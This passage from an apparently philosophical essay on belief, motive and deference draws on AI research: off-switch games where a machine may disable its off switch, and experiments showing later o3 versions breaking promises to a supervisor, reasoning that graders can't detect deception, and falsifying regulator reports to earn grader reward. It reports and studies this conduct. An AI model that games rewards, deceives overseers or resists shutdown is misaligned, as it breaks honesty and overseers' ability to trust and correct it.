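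An unexplained "no" also changes what the robot believes. If the person is wrong one time in ten, the probability that the action is good falls from 0.6 to 0.06/0.42, or about 0.14. The robot would now choose to stay off even if it could switch itself back on. It has become more confident that the action is bad without learning anything about what is wrong with it, just as Ines became more confident that she should refuse without hearing about the closure.

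But the robot defers only because its designers built it to maximise what the person values. If it assigned the same probabilities but valued every outcome at 0, all three options would have equal value. If it valued acting for its own sake, it would disable the switch. Its objective resembles a de dicto moral desire, with the person's preferences in place of what is right. The game illustrates the Humean theory well but is no evidence for it, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the robot the desire at the start.

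### When the robot stops listening

In my example, the robot keeps deferring even if the person is wrong quite often, but this is because the robot is so unsure. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. Rob can therefore gain at most 0.5 by asking, and it does better to book without asking if the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2%.

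Neth also shows that deferring differs from learning. If 2% of Alice's answers are misleading, Rob loses nothing by hearing her answer as long as it can still book the hotel after a "no", which it would do. It loses only if it lets her answer decide what it does. So the robot in the game treats "no" as one more piece of evidence and follows it while the evidence is good enough. It never sets other reasons aside, as Raz's soldier Jeremy does when he obeys.

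*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a machine may have an incentive to disable its off switch, even when the person overseeing it is perfectly rational, if each sees only part of the situation. The machine always defers to someone better informed and never to someone worse informed. Advice between friends often falls between these two cases, because each friend knows something the other doesn't. Tom knows about the closure, but Ines may know things about her savings that he doesn't.

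*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that the robot never learns the person's preferences in an earlier version of the game. In its own version, the person sends messages about what they prefer in a related decision, and the robot uses them to work out what the person values. This is a more realistic way to learn what someone wants, but the messages are less like a bare verdict.

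Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worries that if a programming mistake gives a robot the wrong account of what people might value, a command to shut down may no longer give it any incentive to obey. Carey suggests looking for machines that would still shut down if, say, only one small, verified module worked as intended.

### Obeying with neither a belief nor a desire

A simple module that cuts the power on command would work like the mail rule. It would need neither a belief that it should stop nor a desire to stop. In Howell's terms, this looks like deferring in action without deferring in belief. But Howell at least wants to look presentable when he wears the shirt his wife recommends, whereas the module has no desires. Raz would say that the module can conform to a reason but can't comply with one. The recruit who turns left before forming any opinion comes close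 to this, but unlike the module, he could stop and think.

Suppose an engineer wanted to turn the mail rule into something that had a motive for declining Ines's job. A Humean would tell her to add a goal and beliefs about how to achieve it. The robot in the off-switch game has both. It also has beliefs about what the person values, but it needs no belief about what *it* ought to do, and a Humean wouldn't think it lacked anything required for a motive.

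Scanlon would tell the engineer to add a judgement that there is sufficient reason to decline, and to make the system rational enough to form the matching intention. Smith would ask for much the same, but with a desire instead of an intention. Gregory would ask only for the belief that there is a reason to decline. A judgement internalist would add that if she tested the program and it displayed "I ought to decline", but this had no effect on what it was disposed to do, she would not yet have given it the judgement.

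The language model is harder to classify because it can produce the sentence "I ought to decline" as easily as it produces the letter, and neither shows that it has accepted a verdict. We had other evidence of Ines's belief, since she gave her sister the same advice and would have taken it back if Tom had called to say he was wrong. If a model that had heard only Tom's verdict also did these things without being told to, we would have some reason to say that it deferred in belief. We would still have to ask whether that belief led it to send the letter.

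## What do experiments on language models show about belief and motive?

When a person's beliefs change, something else about them usually changes too. Ines came to believe that she ought to refuse the job just after speaking to a friend, who may have sounded alarmed, so it is hard to be sure that her belief made the difference to what she did. Nobody can make two copies of her, give them opposite beliefs and compare what they do.

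Researchers can copy a language model, train the copies to believe opposite claims, and give both the same task. "Believe" here means only that a model answers questions and acts as though a claim were true. If the copies act differently, the difference in their beliefs caused it. If the same pair of claims changes one model's behavior a lot and another's hardly at all, the two models must differ in something else. A Humean will suspect that they differ in what they want.

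### Two copies with opposite beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on o3, a model that OpenAI released in 2025. Much of the training of such models is reinforcement learning, with an automated grader supplying the reward. A model might learn to do what its designers intend, or to do whatever the grader scores highly. As long as the grader rewards what the designers intend, watching the model's behaviour cannot show which of these it has learned. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

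The researchers trained the model further on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers to change what it believed. They trained one copy on documents saying that OpenAI's grader prefers code that builds lists with a compact expression called a comprehension, while users prefer an ordinary loop. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. Both copies then wrote code. The documents never described a model acting on these preferences, because the copies might have imitated it if they had.

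Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a model may disbelieve such an odd claim or take it for a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that, so it would have looked loyal to users although it was seeking the grader's approval.

The two authorities also have to disagree. In an earlier version of the experiment, the documents described only one authority. One model, which had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that an EU regulation favoured comprehensions. It inferred that the leadership would want to respect the regulation, and used comprehensions. Similarly, if Ines did what Tom recommended, she might have been trying to please her sister, who thinks highly of him. We could find out only by watching what she did when Tom and her sister disagreed.

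The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use comprehensions. If the first uses them 90% of the time and the second 10%, the gap in the grader's favour is 80 percentage points. A gap of zero is harder to interpret, since the model might care about neither authority or about both equally.

To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to its training, which had worked less well than that of the other two versions. They also tested a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On simple Python problems, its average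 gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

### Later versions of o3

The main experiment used four versions of o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each version to cover every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law), with three choices of coding style and both directions of disagreement for each pair. The copies then worked on 14 sets of coding tasks.

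On average, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whichever authority opposed it. When the documents set two of the other authorities against each other, the gap between them changed comparatively little, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general. Siding with the grader rose steeply on short Python problems, but the evidence was mixed on some other tasks, including exercises from an established coding benchmark.

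Hardly anyone cares about coding style, so the researchers repeated the experiment on honesty instead. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

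| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The right-hand column would be misleading by itself, because someone who tested only copies that thought the grader rewarded honesty would have concluded that further training had made o3 more honest. A second task, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified figures in reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

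### Did all the versions hold the same beliefs?

These results point to a change in motive only if the versions held the instilled beliefs equally. When the researchers asked directly who preferred what, every version of o3 was almost always right about the grader. Each version was also usually right about the other authority, and later versions were not consistently more or less accurate about it.

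But a person can know something and fail to think of it when it matters. The later versions mentioned the documents' claims more often in their written reasoning. In the longest stretches of reasoning on ten of the tasks, the latest version mentioned them about 11% of the time, compared with about 1% for the earliest. The mentions also became more accurate. On one task, the share that were correct rose from 75% to 95%.

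Højmark and colleagues therefore looked only at answers in which the model had recalled the claims correctly, and the average gap in the grader's favour still rose. This is the right comparison, but it rests on few answers. On each of those ten tasks, it keeps at most 1.1% of the earliest version's answers, and on several tasks it leaves nothing to compare.

Experience of training may also have made it harder for the model to believe that OpenAI's leaders care about quotation marks, while making it seem quite likely that a grader does. The researchers asked an early and a late version of the model to rate how realistic the documents were. The late version gave slightly lower ratings, but the drop was similar for every authority. The researchers regard this as weak evidence, since a model's rating of a document in front of it may be a poor measure of how firmly training on that document has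 fixed the belief.

Even the direct questions may not measure belief alone, since one model's answers depended partly on whom it was trying to please. That model, a version of gpt-oss-120b that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership, had been taught that EU law favours comprehensions and the leadership favours loops. It answered 99% of questions about the leadership correctly, but only 31% of questions about EU law. In 18% of its answers about EU law, it recalled both preferences and then gave the leadership's anyway, because that was what the leadership would want.

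Together, these checks make it likely that something changed in o3 besides the beliefs the researchers had instilled, but the change was not necessarily in its motivation. The documents described what the grader preferred but did not establish whether a grader was scoring the task at hand. The later versions may have been more inclined to believe that one was, which could have led them to act on the grader's preferences more without caring about them more.

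### What did the later versions want?

If the later versions did differ in motive, they resemble the person Michael Smith calls a fetishist, except that they care about the grader's approval instead of rightness. Such a model uses single quotes only because it thinks the grader likes them, and would switch to double quotes if it learned that the grader didn't. Likewise, it keeps a promise only when it expects to score well for doing so. Smith's charge of fetishism seemed unfair to Ines, who had no way of knowing about the river, but it is much fairer to a model like this.

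This is also how a Humean would explain the behaviour. A general desire for the grader's approval combines with a belief about what the grader approves of to produce a desire to use single quotes. But the researchers varied beliefs about what other parties want or reward, not beliefs about what the model itself should do. A late version of the model might also have come to believe that it ought to satisfy graders, in which case Nagel could say that this belief produced the motive.

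One transcript, which the researchers chose because it was striking, shows how hard this is to settle. A late version of the model recalled that OpenAI's leadership counts any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the task could not be a test of that, because the grader would only run the code. It described what it was about to do as deception, made the promise and broke it. It never wrote that deceiving the supervisor was wrong. If it judged the deception wrong, it acted akratically or resembled the amoralist. If it made no such judgement, its motive never conflicted with its belief about what it should do.

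We also don't know exactly what the motive is. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, says that its definition does not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that pursues it for some other purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. Similarly, a student who gives the examiner the expected answer may want the examiner's good opinion, a high mark or a job. A single exam won't show which, and we would have to see whether the student still tries to please the examiner when there are no more marks to gain.

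### How a motive could spread through training

Training may make a model attend to its grader partly because doing so helps on every kind of task. Suppose training makes 1,000 adjustments to a model, spread evenly over 100 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can benefit from about ten adjustments, while the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 1,000. If there were only two kinds of task, each trick could benefit from 500, and the general strategy would have much less of an advantage.

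*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model in which reasoning about reward, even if very rare at the start, comes to dominate as long as training is varied enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It also predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

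A trait can also spread without helping at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the equation says that the average level of a trait changes by

(covariance of the trait with reward) ÷ (average reward).

For example, suppose that half of a model's answers mention the grader. The average reward is 0.8 for those answers and 0.4 for the others, so it is 0.6 overall. The covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention the grader rises by 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.17, from 50% to about 67%. The calculation is the same whether mentioning the grader improved those answers or they were good for some other reason.

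The researchers illustrate this with a toy scenario in which rewards depend only on how good an action is, and an irrelevant trait tends to go with good actions. Over repeated training, the trait becomes more common. When it goes with bad actions instead, it becomes rarer. If no action has the trait to begin with, training cannot introduce it.

When a model writes about its grader more and more often as training goes on, we shouldn't assume that these thoughts cause its behavior, since they might only accompany it. The experiment on o3 is better evidence because it changed what the model believed about the grader, and the model then acted differently.

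If the effect depends on how varied the training is, we would expect it in only some models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The effect did not appear. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result in a new model is hard to interpret, because the invented documents may not have worked. Still, their own evidence comes from one training run of one family of models, and the failure to replicate it is another reason not to generalise from o3.

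### Models that report how motivated they are

We could also ask models how motivated they are. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rate their motivation to do various tasks from 0 to 100. The five models are much weaker than the best ones now available. They gave high ratings to tasks such as explaining a piece of code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion. When the researchers asked the same question again, the answers were similar, with an average correlation of 0.88.

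In sessions separate from the ratings, the researchers offered a model two tasks and told it to choose one and carry it out. The larger the gap between its ratings of the two tasks, the more likely it was to choose the higher-rated one. When a model made the same choice twice, it had rated the chosen task 12 points higher on average. The model couldn't see its earlier ratings when it chose, so it wasn't just trying to be consistent with them.

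The connection with effort and performance was weaker. Another language model judged the finished work, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the ratings the models gave beforehand, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. Ratings given after the task had a slightly higher correlation, 0.41, but the models could have based those on how much effort their answers seemed to show.

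Nahum and colleagues also added a sentence or two to some of the tasks. Promising a model $1,000 for success raised its reported motivation and made it more likely to choose the task, but such encouragement did not reliably improve its work. Telling the model that its efforts would make no real difference lowered its reported motivation and made its work worse and shorter.

The reports may not be evidence of a motive. They do help predict what a model will do, and on a dispositional theory of desire, reliably choosing one task over another is some evidence of wanting to do it. But models learn from human writing which tasks people find interesting. That knowledge could lead a model both to rate explaining code highly and to choose it, without the rating reflecting any state that produced the choice. The effect of the discouraging message is ambiguous too, since the message also said there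 was no point in trying hard. An employee who puts in less effort after hearing that from a manager may have lost interest, or may just be doing what the manager seems to want.

In a better test, researchers would find the internal state that produces the report, alter it, and see whether the model's choices also changed. Even this test would cover only what models want to do. To learn about amoralists or akrasia, researchers could ask a model which of two tasks it *ought* to do, and offer it the choice in a separate session. If the model regularly said it ought to do one task and then chose the other, its motive would not match its stated judgement.

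### Recognising harm and refusing to help

In 2025, interpretability researchers, who study the activity inside a model, found that language models can represent a request as harmful separately from their tendency to refuse it. In principle, a model could therefore recognise that a request is harmful and still have no inclination to refuse it.

Recognising harm is not the same as judging that one ought not to help, so a model that recognises harm without refusing may only resemble an amoralist. A poisoner knows that arsenic is harmful and chooses it for that reason. A judgement internalist can accept that a belief about harm brings no motivation with it. To threaten internalism, researchers would have to find a state that amounted to the judgement "I should refuse" and show that it could be present with no tendency to refuse.

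Later work has linked a model's representation of its grader more directly to its behaviour. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to exploit for reward. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to suppress its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. The representation therefore helped to produce the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show whether it was a belief that a grader was present or part of a desire for the grader's approval. On the Humean theory, action needs both, so removing either would have the same effect.

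### Does it help to give a model reasons?

Like Tom's verdict, most instructions to a language model come without grounds. Anthropic has moved away from this in training its Claude models. Its previous constitution, the document that describes how Claude should act, was a list of separate principles. The new one, published in January 2026, explains why Claude should act in certain ways, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. It tells Claude that, when its aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, explaining that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. So if a person with the proper authority tells Claude to stop without saying why, Claude already has a general reason not to resist.

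Anthropic changes many things between one model and the next, so comparing successive models can't isolate the effect of the constitution. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) compared different kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a set of fictional dilemmas almost to zero. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on separate audits of its behaviour.

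These results fit the idea that a model does better when it learns the reasons for an instruction, but they don't isolate the effect of explanation. Advising someone about a dilemma differs from facing one in ways other than the presence of reasons, and a story may give the model an example to imitate without explaining anything. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same cases and recommended actions, with about the same amount of text, but include the reasons for only one copy.

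Any such training may also have only narrow effects. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

If explanations do help a model in unfamiliar situations, they might do so by improving the model's beliefs. Ines would have known to warn a friend who was applying to the same office if Tom had been free to tell her about the closure. From his bare verdict, she learned only what to do about her own job. With the explanation, she would have acted better in the new case because she knew more, even if her motives were the same. To find out whether explanations also affect motivation, researchers would need to ask each copy of the model what it should do in a new situation and, when the two copies give the same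 answer, compare how often each acts on it.
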